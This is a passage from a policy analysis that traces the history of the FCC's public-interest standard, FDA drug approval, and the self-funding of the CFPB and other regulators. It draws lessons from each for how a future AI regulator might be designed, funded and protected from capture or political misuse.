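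Senator Clarence Dill, who was in charge of the bill, objected that the amendment let nonprofit stations sell advertising to cover their costs, so they might become much like commercial ones. He also doubted that educators could afford the stations, since a powerful one cost $100,000 to $200,000 to build. By his figures, the commission had at least partly granted 59 of 81 applications from educational institutions. He added that commercial networks carried plenty of educational programs, and counted Wagner's own speeches among them.

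The Senate rejected the amendment by 42 votes to 23. Licenses at the time lasted only six months, so Congress could have redistributed the frequencies by letting the licenses expire. But broadcasters had spent seven years building stations and audiences, and Senator Wallace White warned that the amendment would hit American radio "like a tornado". Short licenses kept broadcasters from gaining legal rights to their frequencies but did much less to keep them from becoming hard to displace. Congress instead told the FCC to study a nonprofit quota. Hearings had begun by October, when the National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports* (1934) covered them. The FCC advised against a quota in January 1935.

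Scholars disagree about how commercial broadcasters came to dominate. McChesney, in *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993), argued that they won a real contest between 1928 and 1935. In his account, their opponents had a workable alternative, but the industry had better lobbyists, a sympathetic commission and airtime to offer politicians.

In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990), the economist Thomas Hazlett argued that the big broadcasters had shaped the licensing scheme from the start. In November 1926, an Illinois judge had protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newcomer's interference, much as if the station owned its frequency. Hazlett took the ruling as a sign that courts could have solved the interference problem. On his account, large broadcasters and politicians preferred licensing because it kept out new stations and gave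 politicians influence over the existing ones, and broadcasters accepted a duty to serve the public in return for this protection.

Hazlett's account better explains why large broadcasters supported a law that looked so harsh on them, and it fits Stigler's theory that industries seek to control the entry of rivals. But it doesn't explain why nonprofit stations did so badly after 1928, since many of them were also established. McChesney's account explains this better, although the Depression would have closed some college stations whatever the commission did.

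If Hazlett is right, legislators should be suspicious when leading AI developers ask for licenses. McChesney's account suggests that an AI regulator's first few decisions may matter more than its statute, because they determine which companies will later have the most to defend.

### How the standard lost its force

The industry once considered the standard a threat. In May 1943 the Supreme Court upheld FCC rules that limited the networks' control over local stations, and declared the public-interest standard concrete enough for such a complicated field. The National Association of Broadcasters' *Special Legislative Bulletin No. 1* (1943) warned that government control of broadcasting was now "an accomplished fact" unless Congress passed a new radio law. Congress did not pass one, but broadcasters had little trouble operating under the existing law.

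In 1946 the FCC published a report, known as the Blue Book, on stations that had promised public service but mostly broadcast advertising and network shows. The FCC said it would consider local programs, discussion of public issues and the amount of advertising when deciding whether to renew licenses. Broadcasters called this censorship. The FCC never denied a station renewal for failing to meet the Blue Book's standards, and in 1951 it renewed the license of WBAL in Baltimore, one of the stations the report had criticized.

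Only about 140 stations lost their licenses for misconduct of any kind between 1934 and 1978. Most were small radio stations, and a common reason was that the owner had lied to the FCC. The FCC was reluctant to take licenses away partly because the penalty was so severe. Until 1960 it could not fine broadcasters itself, so it often had to choose between tolerating a poor station and destroying a business. An AI regulator that could only approve or ban a model might be reluctant for the same reason.

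Outsiders sometimes forced the FCC to apply the public-interest standard more strictly. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, suppressed coverage of the civil rights movement, although about 45% of the people in its area were black. The United Church of Christ asked the FCC to refuse renewal, but the FCC ruled that neither the church nor local viewers had a right to take part in the case and renewed the license for a year. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that representatives of the audience could take part. The FCC held a hearing and renewed the license again. In 1969 the court threw out that renewal and told the FCC to invite new applicants for the license.

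Most of the later weakening came in small steps:

| Year | Change | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Maximum license term rises from three years to five for television and seven for radio | Congress |
| 1981 | Radio stations no longer have to survey their communities' needs | FCC |
| 1984 | Television stations no longer have to do so either | FCC |
| 1987 | The Fairness Doctrine ends | FCC |
| 1996 | Maximum term rises to eight years, and competing applications at renewal end | Congress |
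| 2017 | Stations no longer need a main studio in or near their community | FCC |

The Fairness Doctrine, which dated from 1949, required stations to cover controversial public issues and to give opposing views a fair hearing. By the 1980s the FCC believed the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy at all. In the spring of 1987 both houses of Congress voted to write it into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill in June, and the FCC abolished the doctrine in August. Because the doctrine was only agency policy, the FCC could drop it against the wishes of both houses.

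Until 1996, anyone could file a competing application for a station's frequency when its license expired. Existing owners nearly always won, but in 1969 the FCC gave a Boston television channel to a challenger, which alarmed the industry. The system was also open to political abuse. During the Watergate scandal, people with ties to President Nixon challenged the licenses of two Florida stations that belonged to the *Washington Post*'s parent company. The FCC (2026) explained in a notice about ABC's licenses that, since 1996, it must renew a license if the station has served the public interest, committed no serious violations and shown no pattern of abuse. It can offer the channel to others only after refusing a renewal. This change made poor stations more secure, but it also removed one way to threaten stations over critical coverage.

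Congress never repealed the public-interest standard. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Act of 1934* describes several failed attempts to rewrite or replace the whole Act, including a series of bills between 1977 and 1982. Amendment and non-use weakened the regime instead, as did the shift of viewing to cable channels and streaming services, where broadcasters' public-interest duties don't apply. By Nielsen's measure, broadcast channels had only about a fifth of US television viewing in May 2025.

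### A dormant power returns

Under Brendan Carr, whom President Trump made chairman in January 2025, the FCC has continued to deregulate. In March 2025 it asked the public which of its rules to scrap, in a proceeding called "Delete, Delete, Delete". It later approved Nexstar's takeover of TEGNA, another large owner of local stations. A federal judge in California halted the merger in April 2026, and one FCC commissioner welcomed the ruling in *Gomez Applauds Court Ruling Halting Unlawful Nexstar-TEGNA Merger* (FCC, 2026).

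Over the same period, Carr pressured broadcasters over what they aired. In September 2025 the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said companies could take action on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead", a remark ABC (2026) later quoted in a lawsuit. Nexstar, which needed the FCC's approval for its merger, announced within hours that its stations would not show Kimmel's program, though it denied acting under pressure. ABC suspended the program for several days.

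In April 2026, Trump called for ABC to fire Jimmy Kimmel over a joke. The next day the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for renewal within a month, although none of their licenses would expire before 2028. ABC protested that the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than 50 years, according to TV Tech's *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as 'Unconstitutional Retaliation'*. But the FCC had sent a similar order to Bridge News, a much less prominent company, the day before.

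The FCC's official reason for reviewing ABC's licenses early was an investigation into whether the network's diversity policies discriminated against some employees. MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal* reported that the agency argued in court that stopping the review would "hobble" that investigation. Free Press, an advocacy group that opposes the review, pointed out that another broadcaster, Sinclair, had recently settled a race discrimination case for $100,000 without having to renew its licenses early. Carr also linked the licenses directly to programming. In July, Reason's *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect* (2026) reported that he thought ABC's decision not to broadcast a Trump speech might count against renewal.

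The legal basis for this was old. In May the FCC (2026) reminded broadcasters that, although it had dropped many specific rules over the years, their duty to serve the public had "not been diminished". It also quoted the 1969 ruling against WLBT, in which the court had criticized the FCC for being too lenient. *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* (Noveck, 2026) reported that Carr defended the review in similar terms, telling Fox Business that broadcasters get free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars and owe the public something in return. Wagner had made much the same argument in 1934 on behalf of churches and schools.

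On November 25, 2026, federal judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the FCC's review of ABC station licenses. She concluded that ABC would probably succeed in showing illegal retaliation for its speech, and said this was "not a close case" (AP, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC station licenses for now*, 2026). She declined to issue a broader order against informal threats. FCC Chairman Carr said the agency would appeal (Butts, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*, 2026).

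A regulator can make an effective threat of a power that is too drastic to use routinely. The FCC had put ABC under pressure for seven months without refusing a single license. The stations stayed on the air, but they had to defend themselves against petitions from groups such as the conservative Media Research Center. *Bozell Seeks FCC Refusal To Renew ABC Station Licenses* (Jacobson, 2026) describes that group's filing.

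Radio law therefore failed in two opposite ways. The 1912 Act was so specific that it became obsolete within about a decade. The 1927 standard has lasted nearly a century because officials could reinterpret it without asking Congress, but this also let them ignore it or use it against a critic. Drug law has a narrower standard, which requires a company to prove that its product is safe and effective. A law that let an agency license AI models "in the public interest" would probably last, but a later government could use it to punish a developer whose chatbot gave answers it disliked. Trump already showed concern about such answers in July 2025, when he ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of political neutrality.

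An AI developer might also have a weaker First Amendment defense than ABC. The amendment clearly protects a television network's choice of programs, but courts have not settled how far it protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to rule at that early stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

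## Drug approval and what has kept it in place

The FDA can keep a new drug off the US market until the company proves that the drug is safe and works. Congress created this power long after the drug industry began, in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each time after a drug disaster. The FDA then used it on thousands of products that companies were already selling.

### Two disasters and two laws

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government seize adulterated or mislabeled drugs, but companies did not have to test a drug before selling it. By 1937 Congress had spent years on a bill to replace the Act. Legislators had settled most of their arguments but were still not acting (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). That fall a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It killed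 105 patients (Wax, 1995, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*). The company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing alcohol (The Scientist, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*).

Congress passed the new Act in June 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, a deadline it could extend to 180, the company could go ahead. A drug could therefore reach the market because its reviewer was too overworked to object in time.

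In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was too thin. She kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected around 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had few cases, most of them from samples the company had given to doctors.

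Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, but his bill was losing ground until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Both houses then unanimously passed a stronger version, though they left out the patent limits that drug companies had fought. The law ended automatic approval, so companies now had to wait for the FDA's decision. Companies also had to show that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The FDA usually took this to mean at least two clinical trials.

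### Drugs that were already on sale

The 1962 law also covered drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess whether these drugs worked, and expert panels examined more than 16,000 claims about them. By 1984 the FDA had classed 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051 as ineffective, with 167 still undecided. Companies had to withdraw the ineffective products or change them.

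Some companies resisted. Upjohn sued to keep selling Panalba, a popular combination of two antibiotics, arguing that its wide use by doctors was evidence that it worked. A federal appeals court ruled in 1970 that commercial success was not substantial evidence of effectiveness. In 1973 the Supreme Court let the FDA withdraw a drug without a full hearing if its maker had no well-controlled trials to offer.

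The review was slow, though, and sped up only after health groups sued the FDA and a court imposed a timetable in 1972. It was also easier than it might have been, because doctors could usually prescribe something else in place of an ineffective drug.

The FDA had much less success when consumers had no substitute. In 1977 it proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, because it caused cancer in rats. Dieters and people with diabetes protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban. Later research suggested that the rat results did not apply to humans, so Congress may have been right. The case still supports the view that regulators struggle to take away something people have come to depend on.

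### Why the veto has lasted

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has done the most to explain why the FDA has endured. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. Because the company has to produce the evidence, the FDA can keep a drug off the market without proving that it is dangerous. As with reactor licenses, delay hurts the company, so it wants a well-staffed regulator. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews.

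The FDA also decides on each new drug separately. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies earn more from new drugs than from old ones, partly because of patents, so even a very large and profitable company needs the FDA's goodwill for its next products. And when the FDA refuses a new drug, nobody loses a treatment they were already using. A regulator that approved each new AI model could have a similar advantage, because businesses could keep using the previous model while the regulator decided.

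In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argued that the FDA's authority also rests on its reputation with doctors, scientists and the public. Kelsey became a national hero, and a politician who weakened the agency risked blame for the next thalidomide. Concern for its reputation can also make the FDA too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug are easy to see, while patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know it would have saved them. AIDS activists made those patients visible in 1988, when they protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster approval.

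Finally, companies with approved drugs benefit from the approval requirement, because the cost of trials keeps out some rivals and approval helps persuade doctors to prescribe a drug. Carpenter and Ezell add that doctors and insurers help enforce it, since a company can't easily sell an unapproved drug that doctors won't prescribe and insurers won't cover. AI has no comparable group of professionals between developers and users.

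Legal independence did not help keep drug approval in place. The FDA has a single commissioner, whom the president can dismiss at will, and the secretary of its parent department can overrule it. *Trump v. Slaughter* therefore removed no protection the FDA had relied on.

### The cost in lost drugs

In 1973, Peltzman, whose 1976 model described how politicians balance consumers against industry, published a critical study of the 1962 law. Companies had introduced about 42 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using the earlier data, Peltzman estimated that the number would have stayed close to its old level without the law, so he blamed the law for nearly all of the drop. He also found little sign that ineffective new drugs had cost patients much before 1962. He concluded that, on balance, the law harmed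 consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs would have.

Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also happened in other countries. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug but was not the only cause of the decline. A count of new drugs also gives a useless drug the same weight as a lifesaving one, and the review of older products had found nearly a third of them ineffective.

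The law did not stop the industry from growing. The FDA approved 53 novel drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) in 2025, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. That count isn't strictly comparable with Peltzman's figures, and companies now spend far more on research. But the industry's growth sets drugs apart from nuclear power, where the regulator may have kept its leverage partly because the industry stayed small.

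### Supplements, devices and early approval

Dietary supplements have largely escaped the system. In 1973 the FDA issued rules that would have treated many high-dose vitamins as drugs. Health-food companies and their customers flooded Congress with letters, and in 1976 Congress barred the FDA from limiting the strength of vitamins and minerals in most supplements. A second campaign, against the FDA's plans for stricter enforcement, led to a 1994 law that classed supplements as a kind of food. Companies can now sell supplements without approval, and the FDA has to show that a product is unsafe before removing it from sale. The market grew from about 4,000 products in 1994 to at least 50,000 by 2019.

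With the burden of proof reversed, the FDA did not ban ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss pills, until 2004, after reports had linked it to about 155 deaths. Supplement makers had support that drug companies usually lack, from millions of people who already took their products every day and feared losing them.

Congress regulated medical devices more loosely than drugs from the start. A 1976 law required approval for the riskiest new devices but let a company skip it by showing that its device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This exception became the main route to market. In a 1996 case, the Supreme Court noted that reviewers spent an average of 20 hours on such a device and 1,200 on a full application. Each device can serve as the comparison for the next, so small changes can add up to a product that nobody has tested in patients. AI developers, who update their models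 constantly, could make heavy use of a similar exception.

The FDA itself created the most important shortcut for drugs, accelerated approval, during the AIDS epidemic. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains that since 1992 a company has been able to win approval using a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor shrinkage, that predicts a benefit to patients without measuring it directly. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, but the FDA has less leverage once the drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved by any route in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for four years after its confirmatory trial failed in 2019. In 2022 Congress responded by letting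 the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

### One trial instead of two

In February 2026 FDA commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran its biologics center, announced that the agency would normally require one main trial instead of two. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) acknowledge that a second trial guards against chance results. If a drug does nothing, one trial will wrongly favor it about 250 times in 10,000, while two trials will both favor it only about 6 times. But they argue that scientists now know enough about how drugs work to use other evidence, such as results from related drugs, in place of a second trial. Two badly designed trials may also prove less than one good one, and a main trial can cost $30 million to $150 million.

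The value of the second trial depends on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial each, about 90 good drugs and 22 useless ones would pass, so roughly a fifth of the approved drugs would be useless. With two trials, 81 good drugs would pass and probably no more than one useless one. The supporting evidence would have to screen out most of the 22 useless drugs that pass a single trial.

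The change is smaller than it sounds, because a 1997 law already allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence. BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one main trial. The FDA published a draft of the new policy in June. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the draft does not change the statute, but that the FDA may have to justify any demand for a second trial. That would move some of the burden of proof from the company to the regulator without a vote in Congress.

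Slow rulemaking hampers a new regulator, but it also makes an established one harder to dismantle. As FDA commissioner, Makary often announced policies in articles, podcasts and press releases. According to *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (Turow, 2026), such policies are easier for a successor to reverse and harder to defend in court. Makary resigned in May after disputes with the White House over drug approvals, vapes and the abortion pill, according to AJMC's *Makary to Resign as FDA Commissioner* (2026). In July his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, told a member of Congress that some of the policies published in journals were not official, RAPS reported in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*.

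### Staff cuts and changing leaders

The FDA also lost many of its staff. In April 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the health department would cut about 10,000 positions, including around 3,500 at the FDA, RAPS reported. Hiring tables in FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research* show that the drug center shrank 19%, from 6,044 employees in October 2024 to 4,888 at the end of 2025. Reviewers still met nearly all their deadlines in 2025, though meeting deadlines is weak evidence of how carefully they checked each drug.

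The cuts were part of a wider effort to shrink the government, and drug companies had little to gain from them. Some of the lost capacity is returning. *USFDA to Hire 2,200 Staff After Major Layoffs* (Farhat, 2026) reported in June that the FDA had permission to hire 2,200 people. In November it still had more than 1,000 vacancies (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

The FDA's leadership is less settled. Diamantas's resignation took effect on December 4, and Sara Brenner became the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Some analysts expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Farhat also reported that the FDA had agreed to reassess several rare-disease drugs it had refused to approve. The refusals may have been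 mistaken, and many patients with these diseases have no other treatment. But a company has less reason to accept a refusal if it expects a new commissioner to reopen the case.

### The five routes, and the question of timing

Congress has never come close to repealing the drug approval law, although some members proposed dropping its effectiveness requirement in the 1970s. Congress did the most damage by amending the law to remove supplements from the system. The staff cuts of 2025 starved the FDA of staff. The FDA has also often failed to use its powers over companies that don't finish follow-up studies. Other laws have displaced the approval system only marginally. After most states had passed "right to try" laws, a federal law of 2018 let some patients with life-threatening diseases take experimental drugs without the FDA's permission, but few have done so.

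The history of drug approval is the best evidence against the claim that governments must regulate an industry early or not at all. Drug companies were rich and well organized by 1962, and Congress still gave the FDA the power to block their products. The FDA then used that power to remove drugs that were already earning the companies money.

But each law passed only after a drug had harmed people, and it helped that doctors could trace the harm to one product and that withdrawing the product stopped it. Harm from AI may be harder to trace or reverse. The government also already had something to build on when each disaster came. In 1937 a bill was before Congress, and in 1960 Kelsey worked at the FDA and had a weak power to object. A government that can't yet pass a strong AI law could still draft one and set up a modest regulator, so that both are ready if a disaster makes the law politically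 possible.

Even then, reform might not follow. After the ephedra deaths, Congress made supplement companies report serious injuries but still did not require them to prove their products were safe.

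## Regulators with their own funding

Legislators who expect a later government to underfund a regulator can give it money that does not depend on a yearly vote. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance, has had one of the strongest American arrangements of this kind since 2010. Congress left its funding formula unchanged for 15 years. In 2025, a law nearly halved the maximum it could receive, and its acting director tried to let its money run out.

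### Four ways to pay for a regulator

| Source of money | Examples | Who can cut it | What a cut takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Congress | A smaller sum in the yearly spending act, or no act at all |
| Fees that Congress approves | FDA, NRC | Congress | The same, or letting the power to charge fees expire |
| Assessments the agency sets itself | Federal Housing Finance Agency | The agency's head, or Congress | The head's decision, or a new statute |
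| Transfers from another body | CFPB | The agency's head, or Congress | The head's decision to ask for less, or a new statute |

Most bills, including the yearly spending acts, need 60 votes in the Senate. This protects an agency with its own money, because its opponents need 60 votes to take that money away. An agency that depends on annual appropriations needs 60 votes for its funding every year, and its money stops if no act passes. A president can also ask Congress to cancel money it has already granted, which takes only simple majorities. Congress canceled about $9 billion this way in 2025.

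Budget reconciliation bills are an important exception to the 60-vote rule. They can pass the Senate by simple majority, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. Repealing an agency's legal powers would usually break that rule, while reducing its funding often would not. A party with a narrow majority may therefore find it much easier to cut a regulator's funding than to abolish the regulator.

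### The CFPB's money from the Federal Reserve

The CFPB's director decides each quarter how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a yearly cap. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Congress originally set the cap at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses of $4.98 billion. That came to $598 million in fiscal 2013, and adjustments for rising labor costs would have brought it to $823 million by fiscal 2025. The statute bars the congressional appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers.

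A trade group for payday lenders argued that this funding was unconstitutional, because money may leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two. It held that an appropriation need only authorize spending from a particular source for particular purposes, which the 2010 law did. Congress could presumably fund an AI regulator in the same way, but the ruling left it free to change the CFPB's funding whenever it had the votes.

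The arrangement took control of the budget away from Congress and gave most of that control to the director. The amount requested has therefore changed with the party in the White House. Mogilnicki (2025) notes that an acting director in President Trump's first term requested only $381 million in fiscal 2018, when the cap was $663 million. President Biden's director requested almost $730 million of a possible $785 million in fiscal 2024.

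Lawmakers have made roughly 100 attempts to change the bureau's structure or funding, according to American Banker's *It's all on the line for the CFPB in 2026*. Their first big success came in the reconciliation act of July 2025. Senate Republicans, who had 53 seats, first proposed a funding cap of 0%. Orrick's *Senate Parliamentarian rejects Senate's 0 percent proposal on CFPB funding* (2025) reports that the Senate's parliamentarian advised that this broke the Byrd rule, so it would have needed 60 votes. The Republicans then proposed 6.5%, which stayed in the bill, and the Senate passed the bill 51–50 with the vice president's vote. An amendment to keep the old cap failed because the budget rules required three-fifths of senators to support it.

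The cap for fiscal 2025 fell by nearly half, from $823 million to $446 million, but was still higher than the amount the bureau had requested in 2018.

### A director who would not ask

In February 2025 President Trump fired the bureau's director and put Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in charge of it. Reserves normally protect an agency from a sudden cut, but Vought, who was hostile to the bureau, called its reserves "excessive" and used them to justify requesting no more money that fiscal year. The main reserve fell from $350 million in April to $115 million at the end of September.

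As the reserve ran down, Vought asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether the bureau could still draw on the Federal Reserve. The 2010 law says the transfers come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (November 2025), the office's opinion, concluded that "earnings" meant profits. The Federal Reserve had been running at a loss since 2022, and in 2024 its interest payments exceeded its interest income by about $68 billion. On this reading, it had nothing to transfer, and the bureau's director would have to ask Congress for an appropriation.

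A retired Harvard law professor had proposed this theory in 2024, and several companies that the bureau was suing then used it in court. The bureau first argued against the theory. In April 2025 it dropped its case against one of the companies, the payday lender Ace Cash Express, and later that year it adopted the theory itself.

Three federal judges rejected this theory. On December 30, 2025, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled in Washington that refusing to request money violated her earlier order to keep the bureau running (Cooley, *Judge Rules CFPB's Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction*). Fortune (2025) reported that she called the theory a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau. Vought requested $145 million ten days after the ruling.

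In March 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, permanently barred the bureau from relying on the theory. According to Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026), he reasoned that the director has a duty to request what the bureau needs and no authority to calculate another agency's earnings. He also found that "earnings" here means revenue, since Congress writes "net earnings" when it means profits. Davila added that the government's reading could cut off the bureau's money during an economic crisis, when consumers would need the bureau most (Consumer Finance Monitor).

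A court in Oregon reached the same result in September 2026 in a lawsuit by a group of states. It also found that the refusal violated the separation of powers, according to *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026), a press release from the Attorney General's Office of Minnesota, one of the winning states.

The judges made the director ask for money but largely let him choose the amount. In *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*, Vought (2026) asked the Federal Reserve for $51.7 million in July 2026 and said he was doing so only to comply with the court order. He thought the bureau could do its job with much less. His three requests for fiscal 2026 came to $272.5 million, about 58% of that year's cap and 37% of what the bureau had received two years earlier.

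### The layoffs, and what the design achieved

Vought also tried to cut the bureau's staff from about 1,700 to 207. Jackson blocked the layoffs in March 2025. An appeals panel overturned her order that summer, but the full appeals court set the panel's decision aside in December. The administration then proposed keeping 556 employees and argued that the new cap made some layoffs unavoidable. In June 2026 the appeals court refused to let the cuts proceed immediately and sent the case back to Jackson (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). The following month the bureau and its employees' union agreed that there would be no mass layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

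Even without the mass layoffs, the bureau shrank by a third, from 1,758 employees in fiscal 2024 to 1,174 in March 2026. In May it announced that all staff would have to work from its Washington headquarters, which Reuters said was likely to cause more resignations.

The CFPB's funding design probably saved it from closing. Its opponents could not end its funding by simple majority, and judges had a clear statutory duty to enforce when the director stopped requesting money. But the design did not stop a party with a bare majority from nearly halving the cap on its funding, or the director from requesting little, dropping cases or driving staff away.

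An annual appropriation might have protected the bureau better in one respect, because Congress would have set the amount. A 1974 law limits the president's power to withhold appropriated money, although the Trump administration has contested those limits. A future statute could combine the two designs by making the transfer automatic and setting a minimum as well as a maximum, though a hostile director could still leave the money unspent.

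### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are federally chartered companies that buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them for investors. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to keep them financially sound. The two companies paid its costs, but Congress had to approve its budget each year. Bank regulators such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency did not need this approval.

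This gave the companies' lobbyists a yearly opportunity. In 2006, after investigating false accounting at Fannie Mae, OFHEO reported that the company's managers had tried to obstruct the investigation by directing lobbyists to seek language in a spending bill that would cut OFHEO's funding until its director was replaced. OFHEO finished the investigation anyway and made Fannie Mae hold 30% more capital than the legal minimum.

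Meanwhile, the companies had become indispensable. The mortgages they owned or guaranteed grew from roughly $1 trillion in 1992 to more than $5 trillion in 2008, close to half of all US home loans. In March 2008, as other lenders withdrew from the market, OFHEO reduced Fannie Mae's extra capital requirement from 30% to 20% so that the company could buy more mortgages. The housing market could not do without Fannie Mae, so the regulator relaxed its safety rules even as the danger grew.

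Congress replaced OFHEO in July 2008 with the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which sets its own assessments on the companies without annual approval. The new agency took control of both companies less than six weeks later, and the Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them.

Yearly budget votes were only part of the problem. The 1992 law also set the minimum capital very low, at 2.5% of the companies' assets plus 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed for others, so a better-funded OFHEO would still have had weak rules to enforce. It is unclear from the later record whether letting the regulator set its own assessments would have helped, because the new agency has controlled both companies for almost its entire existence. The case does show that a company can pay all of its regulator's costs and still lobby legislators to cut the regulator's budget.

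### Drug and nuclear fees

A 1992 law lets the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their products, and Congress has to renew it every five years, next by the end of September 2027. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million, and fees cover around two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs. The money paid for hundreds of extra reviewers, and typical review times roughly halved within a decade. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum, a useful safeguard that stops legislators from simply replacing taxpayers' money with the industry's.

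In return, the FDA promises to meet deadlines, such as deciding on 90% of standard applications within ten months. It negotiates these goals with the industry before each renewal. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for drugs approved at other times, and the odds of a serious new safety warning were 4.4 times as high.

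Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. But a larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before deadlines to later safety problems. The share of all new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose only slightly after the fees began, from 3.1% to 3.5%. The evidence therefore counts more against tight deadlines than against fees, and a tax-funded agency could face the same deadlines. Fees made the deadlines possible, though, because companies agreed to pay in exchange for faster decisions.

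The NRC's fees protect it less than they seem to, because they go to the Treasury and Congress still decides each year how much the commission may spend. A 1990 law made the NRC recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Congress later lowered the share to 90%, and a 2019 law now requires the NRC to recover the full cost of most of its work, with a cap on the annual fee for each operating reactor. When Senator Domenici threatened in 1998 to cut the budget by a third, the industry was paying for almost all of it, so the cut would have lowered the companies' bills and saved taxpayers very little.

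### When a few AI developers pay the whole budget

New York will fund its AI regulator by charging the industry. Its frontier-AI law, the RAISE Act, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive developers' safety reports and write further rules. From 2027, large frontier developers will pay pro rata assessments to cover the office's costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. California's law has no such charge. New York's constitution allows spending from state funds only under an appropriation, so the legislature will probably still vote on the office's spending each year, as Congress does on the NRC's.

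Very few companies will pay, which could make the office dependent on the largest. Suppose the office costs $20 million a year and divides the bill by revenue among four developers, which earn $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion. The leader pays $8 million. This is 40% of the office's budget but only 0.02% of the leader's revenue. If the leader left, the other three would have to pay 67% more to keep the office at the same size. The dependence grows as the industry consolidates:

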